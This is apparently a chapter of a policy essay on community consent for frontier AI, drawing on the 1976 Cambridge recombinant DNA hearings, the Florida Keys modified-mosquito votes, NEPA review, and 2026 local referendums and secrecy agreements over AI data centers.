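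Wu and colleagues warn that synthetic opinions may not substitute for a community's actual voices, and that biased training data could skew them. Their method includes correcting the results against a real survey, but they lacked the money to do so. The main concerns in the synthetic opinions did resemble those in national polls, so the technique might help a developer draft questions before meeting anyone. It can't supply consent, because a simulated resident has no authority to agree. A developer could also keep switching models until it got the answer it wanted.

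AI could instead help real residents prepare for hearings. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a tool in which an imaginary environmental advocate and executive debate evidence about data centers. Fifteen people used it to prepare for a simulated town hall. Some found the characters simplified or biased, and the executive left out some evidence that conflicted with its priorities. Still, users can check the sources and reach their own view.

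### Cambridge and recombinant DNA, 1976

Hearings have occasionally dealt with research itself. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an altered microbe might escape and make people ill. Others thought this very unlikely, and nobody had enough evidence to settle the disagreement. The city faced uncertainty similar to that of a government asked to approve an AI training run.

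The city council held open hearings on 23 June and 7 July before overflowing crowds. On the day of the first hearing, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, released safety guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. In MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were not scientists.

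At the second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In a letter to the council, Sullivan explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He also ruled out a panel of biologists because it would be hard to find any who had not already taken a side.

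So Sullivan picked residents with no stake in the research. They included a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse, an infectious disease doctor, and a businessman who had been mayor. They had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. They could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports, and could hire scientific consultants if Sullivan agreed. They had no power to stop an experiment themselves, but they advised a council that did.

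The board worked for about four months. It visited laboratories and heard scientists from both sides, and at one session it had them argue their cases and question each other, as in a trial. The council extended the moratorium by another three months. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. Vellucci wanted another 90-day ban, but according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, the council settled on 30 days.

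On 7 February the council voted 9 to 0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Even Vellucci voted for it, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes. Its main provisions were:

- Every laboratory in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, which otherwise bound only institutions that took the agency's money.
- P3 experiments had to use microbes that scientists had weakened so that they would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.
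- Laboratories had to test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect them in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- A new city committee reviewed every proposal and inspected the laboratories. Each institution's own safety committee needed at least one member from the community.
- The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory.

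The Cambridge board is probably the best precedent for lay people governing risky research. The moratorium let its members study the question before Harvard decided it for them. They also had months rather than minutes to consider it, and the question was narrow. That narrowness was a drawback too, because the board did not have to consider what genetic engineering might do to people outside Cambridge. One official chose all the members, and a less scrupulous one could have picked people who would give the desired answer.

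The council revived the board in November 1980 to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The ordinance did not drive the industry out, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Cambridge Day says that the 1976 debate led to that boom, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway. The feared epidemics never happened, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. With hindsight the safeguards were stricter than necessary, though nobody could have known that in 1976.

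### The Florida Keys and modified mosquitoes, 2016

The Florida Keys had to decide whether to allow a trial release of mosquitoes in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of a few hundred homes near Key West. Oxitec, a British company, had altered male *Aedes aegypti*, a species that spreads dengue and Zika, so that their offspring would die before adulthood. It wanted to test whether releasing the males would shrink the local mosquito population.

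The decision belonged to the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District, whose five commissioners are elected. The district had heard years of argument at its public meetings. Supporters pointed to a dengue outbreak in Key West in 2009 and 2010, and to mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Opponents worried about effects on the environment and about biting females being released by mistake. Many also objected to being part of an experiment they had not agreed to. In August 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration found that the trial would not significantly affect the environment, which left the choice to the district.

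The district put the question to voters on 8 November, with separate ballots for Key Haven and for the county. Neither vote was binding, though most of the commissioners had promised to respect the outcome. About 58% of voters in the county said yes, and about 65% of those in Key Haven said no.

Either result could reasonably count as the community's answer. Dengue spreads between neighbourhoods, so the whole county stood to benefit from a successful trial. But most of the county's voters did not live where the mosquitoes would be released. Later that month the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to go ahead with a trial somewhere other than Key Haven. In effect they gave the neighbourhood a veto it did not have in law, but they did not promise the next neighbourhood a vote of its own.

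The trial then stalled. Responsibility for such mosquitoes passed to the Environmental Protection Agency, and Oxitec applied again with a newer version whose female offspring die while the males survive. The agency approved a trial in May 2020, and the commissioners agreed that August, again by 4 to 1. They held no new referendum, although the mosquito and the sites had changed since the 2016 vote. In April 2021 Oxitec set out boxes of eggs on three islands in the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in the United States.

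Oxitec reported in 2022 that the inserted gene had disappeared from the wild population within two or three months. The district could therefore end the experiment by not putting out more eggs, which made it less serious to proceed on a divided vote. A developer could not end an open-weight release by ceasing to distribute the weights.

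## Could environmental impact review be a template for frontier AI?

Before the Florida Keys voted on a trial of modified mosquitoes, the US Food and Drug Administration had to decide whether the trial would significantly affect the environment. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Most countries now have a similar law, and some legal scholars have proposed an equivalent for AI.

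### From permit application to lawsuit

NEPA covers projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. A private project usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer asks a federal agency for a permit, land or money. If it needs none of these, NEPA does not apply.
2. The agency checks whether the project belongs to a category that it has already found to be normally harmless. The Government Accountability Office reported an official estimate in 2014 that about 95% of reviews end here.
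3. If the project isn't in such a category and the agency is unsure how serious the effects would be, it writes a short environmental assessment. This leads either to a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the review, or to a full study.
4. The full study is the environmental impact statement. It describes the project's effects, the harm nobody can avoid, and the feasible alternatives, including not going ahead. Fewer than 1% of reviews get this far.
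5. Traditionally, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other governments, and answers them in the final version.
6. The agency makes its decision and explains it.
7. Opponents can ask a federal court to overturn the decision. The judges check whether the agency considered the effects reasonably, not whether they would have decided the same way.

### A duty to study, not to refuse

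The Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows how little the Act forbids. A company wanted to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington state. The Forest Service compared five options in its impact statement, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. It warned that development around the resort would pollute the valley's air and harm a herd of mule deer. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for limiting the damage before it could issue a permit.

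The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Court held that the Forest Service could approve the resort even if the whole herd died, as long as the agency had properly studied the effects. NEPA, it wrote, "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The law requires agencies to inform and consult the public, but it doesn't let the public veto a project.

The Court did think the procedure was almost certain to influence decisions, because it makes an agency examine the harm before committing itself and lets everyone else examine it too.

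### What would a statement for a training cluster cover?

Suppose a company wants to build a training cluster on a site with wetlands and needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill them. The Corps would study the loss of wetland and wildlife, and probably the noise, the water use and the exhaust from any on-site gas turbines. It would also consider alternatives, such as a smaller building. Neighbours would learn a fair amount about the building, but probably nothing about what the models trained there might do.

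One reason is the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor. A residents' group argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to study how living with the risk of another accident would harm their mental health and their communities. The Court held that an effect, however severe, counts under NEPA only if it follows closely from a change in the physical environment, and that a risk is not such a change. If strict federal rules forced hospitals to close and patients died as a result, the Court said, those deaths would not be environmental effects.

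Anxiety about powerful AI would therefore not count, and neither would fraud or job losses. Physical damage caused by AI might still count, because a footnote in the ruling distinguishes the fear of an accident from the effects of the accident itself, which the regulators had studied. If someone used a model to sabotage a chemical plant, for example, the resulting spill would be a change in the physical environment.

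The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) largely closes that opening. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The board's environmental impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long but did not fully analyse the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court cancelled the approval because of this gap.

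The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Five justices held that an agency need not study even the foreseeable effects of separate projects, especially projects it has no power to regulate. They also told courts to defer to agencies on how far a study should reach. The other three agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no authority to refuse the railway because of the oil.

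The Army Corps regulates wetlands, not AI models. An opponent of the cluster could argue that the building exists to train models, so a training run is part of its operation, just as the trains were part of the railway's. That seems right for the electricity and water a run uses. But a model may not exist when the Corps issues the permit, the developer decides later whether to release it, and any misuse depends on someone else's choice. Even if a court found a gap in the statement, it would not necessarily cancel the permit.

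An older case is closer to the cluster example. In 1985 the Army wanted to renovate a laboratory in Utah to test new toxins and biological agents. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), the court ruled that the Army did not have to study the tests because they were "contemplated" but not yet "proposed", although its assessment of the building itself was inadequate. The Army would have run those tests itself, whereas the Corps has a much weaker connection to whatever an AI company does with its chips.

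### Stopping a release until someone studies it

The best precedent for reviewing a release is a proposed field test of bacteria. Two scientists at Berkeley had altered bacteria that help frost form on crops to remove that ability, and wanted to spray them on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. This would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms, and it needed approval from the NIH. The NIH's advisory committee backed the plan in October 1982 by only 7 votes to 5, and the director postponed a decision. The scientists then cut the number of test sites from six to one, and in April 1983 the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour.

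The Foundation on Economic Trends, an activist group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued with several others. A judge stopped the test in May 1984, a week before it was due, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985).

In its own impact statement on genetic engineering in the 1970s, the NIH had named the spread of altered organisms as a possible hazard and warned that stopping the experiments would not stop an organism that was already spreading. The same is true of published model weights. Yet the committee's record on the Berkeley test contained only one sentence about the danger, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal, which said that few living bacteria would leave the site and that natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody had examined what would happen if some did survive. The court added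 that the NIH could not use uncertainty about the effects as an excuse, because great uncertainty was a reason to study them more.

The D.C. Circuit also addressed when an agency must do the study, which under NEPA is at the "point of commitment". The NIH had not reached that point in 1978, when it gave its director the power to allow releases, but it had when the director approved a particular release. For an open-weight release, the equivalent point is just before publication.

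The case has limits as a model for AI. Model weights, unlike bacteria, are not part of the physical environment. The test also needed NIH approval, whereas no federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model. The NIH's power came from its funding, because any institution that took its money for this kind of research needed its approval for all such experiments, including those the institution funded in other ways. Private companies could submit their plans voluntarily, and the trial judge declined to extend the order to them.

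The ruling also didn't settle whether the release was a good idea. In an earlier case, a court refused to stop genetic experiments after the government had finished its impact statement (*Mack v. Califano*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1978). The foundation lost its next challenge when a court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for another test of altered bacteria (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). A company and the Berkeley scientists each sprayed their bacteria in April 1987, nearly three years after the original date. Neither test is known to have done any harm.

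### Less review since 2023

Congress and two presidents have since cut NEPA back. In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which had written NEPA rules for every agency since the 1970s, had no authority to issue binding rules. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that President Trump told the council in January 2025 to rescind its rules. The council did so that year and confirmed the repeal on 8 January 2026 in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Each agency now works mainly from its own procedures, according to Pillsbury.

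Some of NEPA's most useful features were in the council's rules, not the Act. The Act requires an agency to consult other public bodies and, since 2023, to invite public comments when it begins a full environmental impact statement. The duty to circulate a draft to the public and respond to opposing views came from the rules. Many agencies can now choose whether to keep doing this.

A July 2025 presidential order aimed to reduce environmental review of AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It told agencies to look for types of data center work they could exempt from individual study, and to presume that federal funding doesn't trigger NEPA if it covers less than half of a project's cost. That month, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers.

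A much broader change was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The bill would limit the length of lawsuits and the scope of NEPA reviews, and would make permits harder to revoke (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The House approved it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. According to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026), it would also set deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews and make some large computing customers pay for the transmission lines they need. The bill then needed only the president's signature. The White House welcomed the vote in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026).

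The bill divided environmentalists. Lavelle and Gearino (2026) report in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* that many clean-energy advocates consider faster permits crucial for replacing fossil fuels. Others think the bill dangerously weakens NEPA. Several tribal groups still opposed it after changes meant to ease their concerns about consultation.

Less environmental review probably matters most on federal land, where local zoning laws generally don't apply and a federal environmental study may be the neighbours' only formal chance to comment on a data center. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that Congress require state and local approval whenever a data center there uses state or local resources, such as an aquifer or a regional power line. Communities could then reject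 a project that broke their standards, a power NEPA has never given them.

### What an AI impact statement could contain

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for police software in 2017, using NEPA as the model. The AI Now Institute published a similar framework for public agencies in 2018. Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete and publish an impact assessment before automating certain decisions. All three concern government use of software, and extending the idea to a frontier model would take more work.

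Congress would first have to say that effects on people count even when nothing physical changes, or *Metropolitan Edison* would exclude most of the harms people worry about. A statement on a proposed release could then contain:

- The alternatives, such as keeping the model private, letting only approved testers use it, offering a hosted release, or publishing the weights, with the expected benefits and harms of each.
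- The evidence on dangerous abilities, including how the developer tested for them and what it still doesn't know.
- Severe but unlikely outcomes. The council's rules once required a "worst case analysis" when important information was missing. In 1986 it replaced this with a summary of credible scientific evidence, after critics complained that worst cases encouraged speculation. *Robertson* held that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis, so an AI law would have to say what it wanted.
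- The main objections from the public and outside experts, and an answer to each.

The statement would also have to inform someone's decision. If the developer both writes the statement and makes the decision, the process would differ from the disclosure laws in California and New York mainly by requiring a discussion of alternatives and answers to comments. A new federal approval for releases would be closer to NEPA. A more modest option, modeled on the NIH, would require developers that want federal AI contracts to accept a review of all their frontier releases, including models the government never buys. A company could avoid review by giving up the contracts.

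Enforcing a review requirement would be harder for frontier AI than for a railway, because people who sue in federal court generally have to show that a decision threatens them with a specific injury. Someone who lives beside the track can do that fairly easily, but someone who might be defrauded by a person using a model probably can't.

### Is the delay worth it?

The best argument for an AI version is that it would make developers consider alternatives while they can still choose them. NEPA has sometimes had this effect. In 1992, Energy Secretary James Watkins told a congressional committee, "Thank God for NEPA", because the review had kept the department from rushing into the wrong technology for a new weapons-material reactor. California's AI law doesn't require a developer to compare a release with a more cautious one.

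A duty to answer objections would also make it harder to ignore a known hazard. The NIH's scientists may well have been right that the bacteria were safe, but they hadn't shown why. One appeals judge, though otherwise impatient with the lawsuit, saw considerable merit in putting all the environmental reasoning in a single document that outsiders could check.

The same judge warned that it would be a "national catastrophe" if lawsuits crippled genetic engineering, and complained that the foundation had sued without ever commenting to the NIH. Delay is well documented. The Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The Utah railway won approval in December 2021, but construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting,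 found that agencies won about 80% of appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022, and that the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review.

Most of the lawsuits that reached an appeals court delayed a project without overturning the government's decision. The justices in the *Seven County* majority also blamed lawsuits for the length of impact statements, reasoning that an agency that fears losing in court will study everything it can think of. In that case, the board approved the railway after a 3,600-page impact statement.

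These figures don't capture changes that developers make early to avoid trouble. The Berkeley scientists dropped five of their six sites before anyone sued, although they did so because of the NIH's committee, not NEPA. Nobody has a good estimate of how often the prospect of review improves a project, so NEPA's burdens are much easier to count than its benefits.

A two-year study would make no sense for most AI models, because developers release new ones every few months. A long impact statement would also add little before a hosted release, since the developer can start with a small group of users and switch the model off later.

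The case for review is stronger when a developer plans to publish the weights of a highly capable model. Publication is permanent, and the developer can usually offer a hosted version during the review, so most users would lose little by waiting, though researchers who need the weights themselves would lose more. A workable version might allow 60 days for comments and 30 for answers, let only people who had commented sue, and give judges a short deadline. Such a review could still end with the release of a dangerous model, just as NEPA would have allowed the ski resort even if it had wiped out the entire deer herd. But the developer would first have to explain publicly why a hosted release was not enough.

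## What have communities decided about AI data centers?

A federal environmental review lets neighbors comment on a planned data center, but their town or county can often refuse the project through its ordinary powers over land, water and taxes. In 2026, dozens of American communities voted on data centers, and nearly all chose tighter limits.

### How a town can stop one

A large data center usually needs several local decisions, and a town can use any of them to hold it up:

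- Zoning rules set out what owners may build on each piece of land. A developer who wants to build on farmland normally needs the council to rezone it.
- A special permit allows a particular use on conditions, such as a limit on noise. A council that refuses one generally needs reasons that would stand up in court.
- Many cities control the water and sewer connections. State regulators usually decide on big power lines, so there a town can only argue its case.
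- A council can refuse a tax agreement or public financing. That doesn't forbid the project, but it may make the site less attractive than another town's.
- Under a moratorium, the council stops accepting applications for a fixed period while it writes new rules.
- In some places residents can force a vote. In an initiative they propose a new rule, while a referendum lets them strike down one that officials have already passed, as MultiState explains.

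These powers are weaker than a Finnish council's veto over a nuclear waste repository. A developer whose land already has the right zoning may not need the local council's agreement, and a state legislature can override local rules. If a project already has its permits, courts often exempt it from restrictions the town adopts later. Residents who hear about a data center late may therefore be able to stop only future projects.

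### The votes of 2026

By 13 November 2026, American voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers that year, and 46 of the results limited development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), an article for the election tracker Ballotpedia. Most of the votes took place on 3 November. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters that day passed five complete bans in California, Florida and Ohio, and twelve partial bans in Kansas, Maine and Ohio. Other measures tightened zoning, or required voters to approve any project that would use more than a set amount of land, electricity or water.

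The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large development. The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor, who opposed it, said it was too expensive for a small city and covered other businesses too. Voters may therefore have rejected it for reasons other than support for data centers.

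Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that on 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center. Residents had forced the vote by petition after the council approved the bonds in July. The city will lease the project to the developer's companies, which will make agreed payments instead of ordinary property tax. Construction had begun earlier in the year, and McCauley notes that the vote was not directly on whether to build. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium, and on 15 December, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centers that need 25 megawatts or more.

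The record shows that opposition to data centers is widespread and wins when it reaches the ballot. But most of these votes happened because residents were angry enough to collect signatures or officials were worried enough to ask. Towns that are content with their data centers have little reason to hold a vote, so the results don't show that 98% of American towns would refuse one.

*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes moratoriums adopted by four city councils. Boise, Idaho, imposed one on 10 November although nobody had applied to build a very large data center there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027. Memphis rejected an 18-month pause in a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August.

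A proposed one-year moratorium on data centers failed in Arkansas's most populous county, where it received 8 of the 10 votes it needed. The clerk had announced that it passed, then found that she had miscounted, as Vrbin (2026) reports in *Data center moratorium in Arkansas’ most populous county didn’t pass, review finds*.

New York State has paused new data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay that had local support. A statewide pause can override a community willing to host a project, much as Nevada's refusal overrode Nye County's willingness.

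### Port Washington, from first proposal to vote

Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 13,000 people on Lake Michigan, came to its data center by way of a chip factory that it didn't get. In 2024 regional development groups were looking for a factory site, and a broker offered landowners near the city $42,000 an acre. City officials signed secrecy agreements to learn more, which angered residents. The factory plan fell through that autumn, but the land was still under contract, according to Ziehm, in *How a $15B data center campus ended up in Port*. Mayor Ted Neitzke asked what the city should do to be ready for the next project, and one of the groups soon called back to ask about data centers. Events then moved quickly:

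- In late 2024 the city hired advisers and met Cloverleaf, a company that prepares sites for data centers. Officials told Cloverleaf that they would not sign another secrecy agreement.
- In early January 2025 the council discussed the plan in public for the first time. Later that month it agreed to annex 1,900 acres from the neighbouring town.
- In June the public learned that Vantage Data Centers would be the developer.
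- On 19 August the council approved a development agreement with Vantage.
- That autumn OpenAI and Oracle emerged as the users of the $15 billion campus. Meetings about routes for its power lines drew a crowd of opponents, who accused the city of approving the project behind closed doors.

The residents had seven months' notice before the main contract, but throughout that time they did not know which companies would use the buildings. Neitzke said that the city had been very open and that people "started paying attention at different points". But in November 2026 a judge ruled that the city had broken Wisconsin's open records law in handling a request for documents about the project, according to *Port Washington data center* (Calvi, 2026).

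Early objections had some effect. The city wrote rules on noise, light and wetlands into its zoning code and agreements, and it could insist on them because Vantage needed the annexation.

Vantage offered to pay upfront for $175 million of infrastructure, including water mains, sewers and a water tower (The Daily Reporter, 2025). The city would repay it through a tax increment district, in which local governments use the extra property tax from new buildings and rising property values there to pay for the development. Opponents calculated that Vantage would receive more than $458 million over 18 years, including interest, and called this a public subsidy. The city replied that all of the money would come from Vantage's own taxes.

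Both descriptions can be accurate. Local governments are giving up hundreds of millions of dollars if Vantage would have built without the deal, but if it would not have come, the city gives up nothing it would otherwise have had. Opponents argued in a lawsuit that Vantage would have built anyway, and a judge dismissed the suit in September 2026 (Schulz 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*).

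Meanwhile a residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, had collected more than 1,000 signatures for an ordinance. Voters were asked whether to bar the city from creating a tax district with a base value or project costs of $10 million or more without majority voter approval, according to the ballot text in WUWM's *Port Washington voters approve TID referendum* (2026). The text did not mention data centers, and a yes vote would not affect the Vantage deal. Business groups sued to keep the ordinance off the ballot, but a judge refused to block the vote. On 7 April 2026 the ordinance passed by about 2,710 votes to 1,371, with turnout of nearly 51%, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026).

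The judge dismissed the business groups' case in October, though a higher court could still hear a challenge (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). Port Washington's voters can therefore veto the next large tax district, including one for housing or a factory, but the data center that provoked them is under construction.

### Secrecy agreements

Port Washington's refusal to sign a second secrecy agreement is fairly unusual. These nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) forbid officials to reveal who wants to build, what they want to build, or sometimes that a project exists. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* found NDAs in four of the state's seven largest data center projects. It also reports that 25 of 31 projects in Virginia had them. In one New Mexico county, staff signed an agreement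 that kept the county's elected officials from knowing about a $165 billion project.

In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the city's development corporation signed a secrecy agreement with a shell company, Balloonist LLC, in December 2023. The following July the council voted 12–0 for a preliminary contract with another shell company, and in November it created a tax district. Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data center. The city announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, and Meta confirmed in December 2025 that the project was its own. One resident replied to a post by Meta that the city would have been honoured to have the chance to decline.

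Developers say they need confidentiality because competitors could learn where they plan to expand and landowners might raise their prices. Those are good reasons to hide a company's name in early conversations, but they don't explain why a council should hide the type of facility while it is voting on a contract. Secrecy also helps developers bargain. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), David Cuillier, who studies freedom of information at the University of Florida, says companies gain an advantage by controlling what each community knows while they look for the best deal.

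Some officials refuse to sign secrecy agreements for data centers. The news organisation Spotlight PA (2026) interviewed an elected official named High, who would not promise to keep a project secret from constituents and so never met the company. Spotlight PA found at least eight secrecy agreements in Pennsylvania. At the start of 2026, legislators in Wisconsin, Florida, Michigan and New Jersey were considering bills to ban these agreements for data centers.

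A secrecy agreement is a modern form of Decide-Announce-Defend, and it does the same damage as the denials in Searsport in the 1970s. It also makes the council's vote weaker evidence of consent, because residents can't tell their representatives what they think of a project they have never heard of.

### What were the voters deciding?

Most stated reasons for opposing data centers are local. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The cities that paused construction cited electricity, water, noise and emissions.

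In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied 798 Reddit posts about data centers. They had a language model sort the posts by stance, then grouped the 243 that opposed data centers by theme. About 43% were mainly about water and electricity use, 34% were about secrecy and disputed approval processes, 13% were political calls for a pause, and 8% were about who would profit and who would pay. None of the groups was about the dangers of AI itself.

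The method may have missed some of that concern. Koyama and colleagues told the model to count complaints about resources, costs or health as opposition, but gave it no similar rule for complaints about AI. If someone wrote only that AI would destroy jobs, the model might have counted the post among the 57% with no stance. Reddit users are also not typical voters, and the posts end in January 2026, before nearly all of that year's votes.

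Surveys also tend to show unfavourable views of data centers. In a 2026 Pew survey that Koyama and colleagues cite, 39% of Americans thought data centers were bad for the environment and 4% thought they were good for it. The split was 38% to 6% on home energy costs and 30% to 6% on the quality of life of people nearby. A national Marquette Law School survey in February found that 62% thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. One survey found more favourable views, with 45% expecting a data center to benefit their community and 19% expecting harm, but it came from Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment to data centers.

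In 2025 Pew also found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Some of them presumably voted against data centers for that reason, but the surveys don't show how many. Official statements can't settle the question either. Zoning deals with the effects of land use, so a council that wanted to slow down AI would still be wise to cite noise and water.

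The safest interpretation is that voters were judging a building and how officials had approved it. Even someone who voted against a data center because of AI could not say on the ballot which models were acceptable, or on what terms. Port Washington voted on tax districts and Clarksville on bonds, so neither result shows whether the public accepts a particular training run. If a town refuses a project, the developer may also simply build it elsewhere.

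### The case for saying yes

Tax revenue is the supporters' best local argument. Residential taxpayers fund 80% of Port Washington's budget, according to the City of Port Washington's *Port Washington Data Center Campus*, and state law limits how much the city can raise. Neitzke thought the data center could almost double the value of taxable property and halve residents' tax bills, or at worst hold them steady. Much of that money would not reach the city until the tax district closed. But an ageing town with a shrinking budget also takes a risk by refusing a data center, which people can easily overlook at a hearing about noise.

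The city also argued that this data center would cause fewer problems for its neighbours than most. It expected the campus to use 22,000 gallons of water on a peak day, less than 2% of the city's daily use, and said that Vantage had to pay for all the power infrastructure it needed. If the city is right, the most common objections to data centers are much weaker in Port Washington, but the complaints about process still apply.

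Jobs are a weaker argument. Building the four halls will provide several years of construction work, but a finished data center employs few people for its size. Koyama and colleagues cite earlier research in which residents doubted that the jobs justified the burden.

Business groups object to holding these votes at all. They say developers will avoid a city where a referendum can undo months of negotiation, and that housing and ordinary businesses will suffer too. The Badger Institute's *Process and uncertainty likely to scare off developers* makes this case against Port Washington's ordinance. The worry is reasonable for a $10 million threshold, which a mid-sized housing project could reach, but it has less force against a vote on a $15 billion campus, which will change the city far more than most council decisions.

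Finally, supporters say that the country needs the computing power. Neitzke was reassured to learn that OpenAI and Oracle would use the campus, because that made it a matter of "global dominance and national security". This argument is about AI rather than land or water. If a mayor can count AI's national importance in a project's favour, residents can fairly count AI's dangers against it, though neither will have any say over what the companies train there.

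## Who is affected by a training run or a model release?

A vote on a data center gives a say to the people of one town or county, but the models trained there may affect people anywhere. Political philosophers have two main principles for deciding who should have a say in a decision. One includes everyone the decision affects, and the other everyone who has to obey it.

### Everyone whom a decision affects

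In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the all-affected principle its usual modern wording, that people should have a right to take part in a government whose decisions affect them. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, notes a popular example, in which a country builds a nuclear power station close to its border and the neighbouring country shares the danger but has no vote. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, use a novel to extend the idea to the whole world. In the novel, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get a better climate and others get worse storms, but the losers abroad have no democratic way to influence the project. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to AI systems, which already influence who gets a loan or a university place.

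The philosopher Robert Goodin worked out where the principle leads if we take it strictly. The argument of Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, runs roughly like this:

1. We can't limit the vote to people whom a decision actually affects, because that depends on what the voters decide. Suppose a vote will settle whether a developer publishes a model's weights or only hosts the model. Someone whom criminals could defraud only with the published weights is affected if publication wins, but not if hosting wins.
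2. So the vote should go to everyone whom any possible outcome could affect.
3. Somebody also chooses the options on the ballot, and that choice affects people too. We therefore have to consider every possible outcome of every possible agenda.
4. Almost anyone could be affected by something that might be on the agenda.

On this reading, the principle means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin accepts this as an ideal, though an impractical one. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but concludes that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

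*Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake will vote at random and won't change the result. This is wrong for small communities. If the rest of the world's 8.2 billion people voted at random on a question that concerned only a county of 50,000, the county would lose more than a quarter of the time even if it voted unanimously. Real outsiders wouldn't vote at random either, since many would like cheaper AI and none would live with the noise of the data center's cooling fans.

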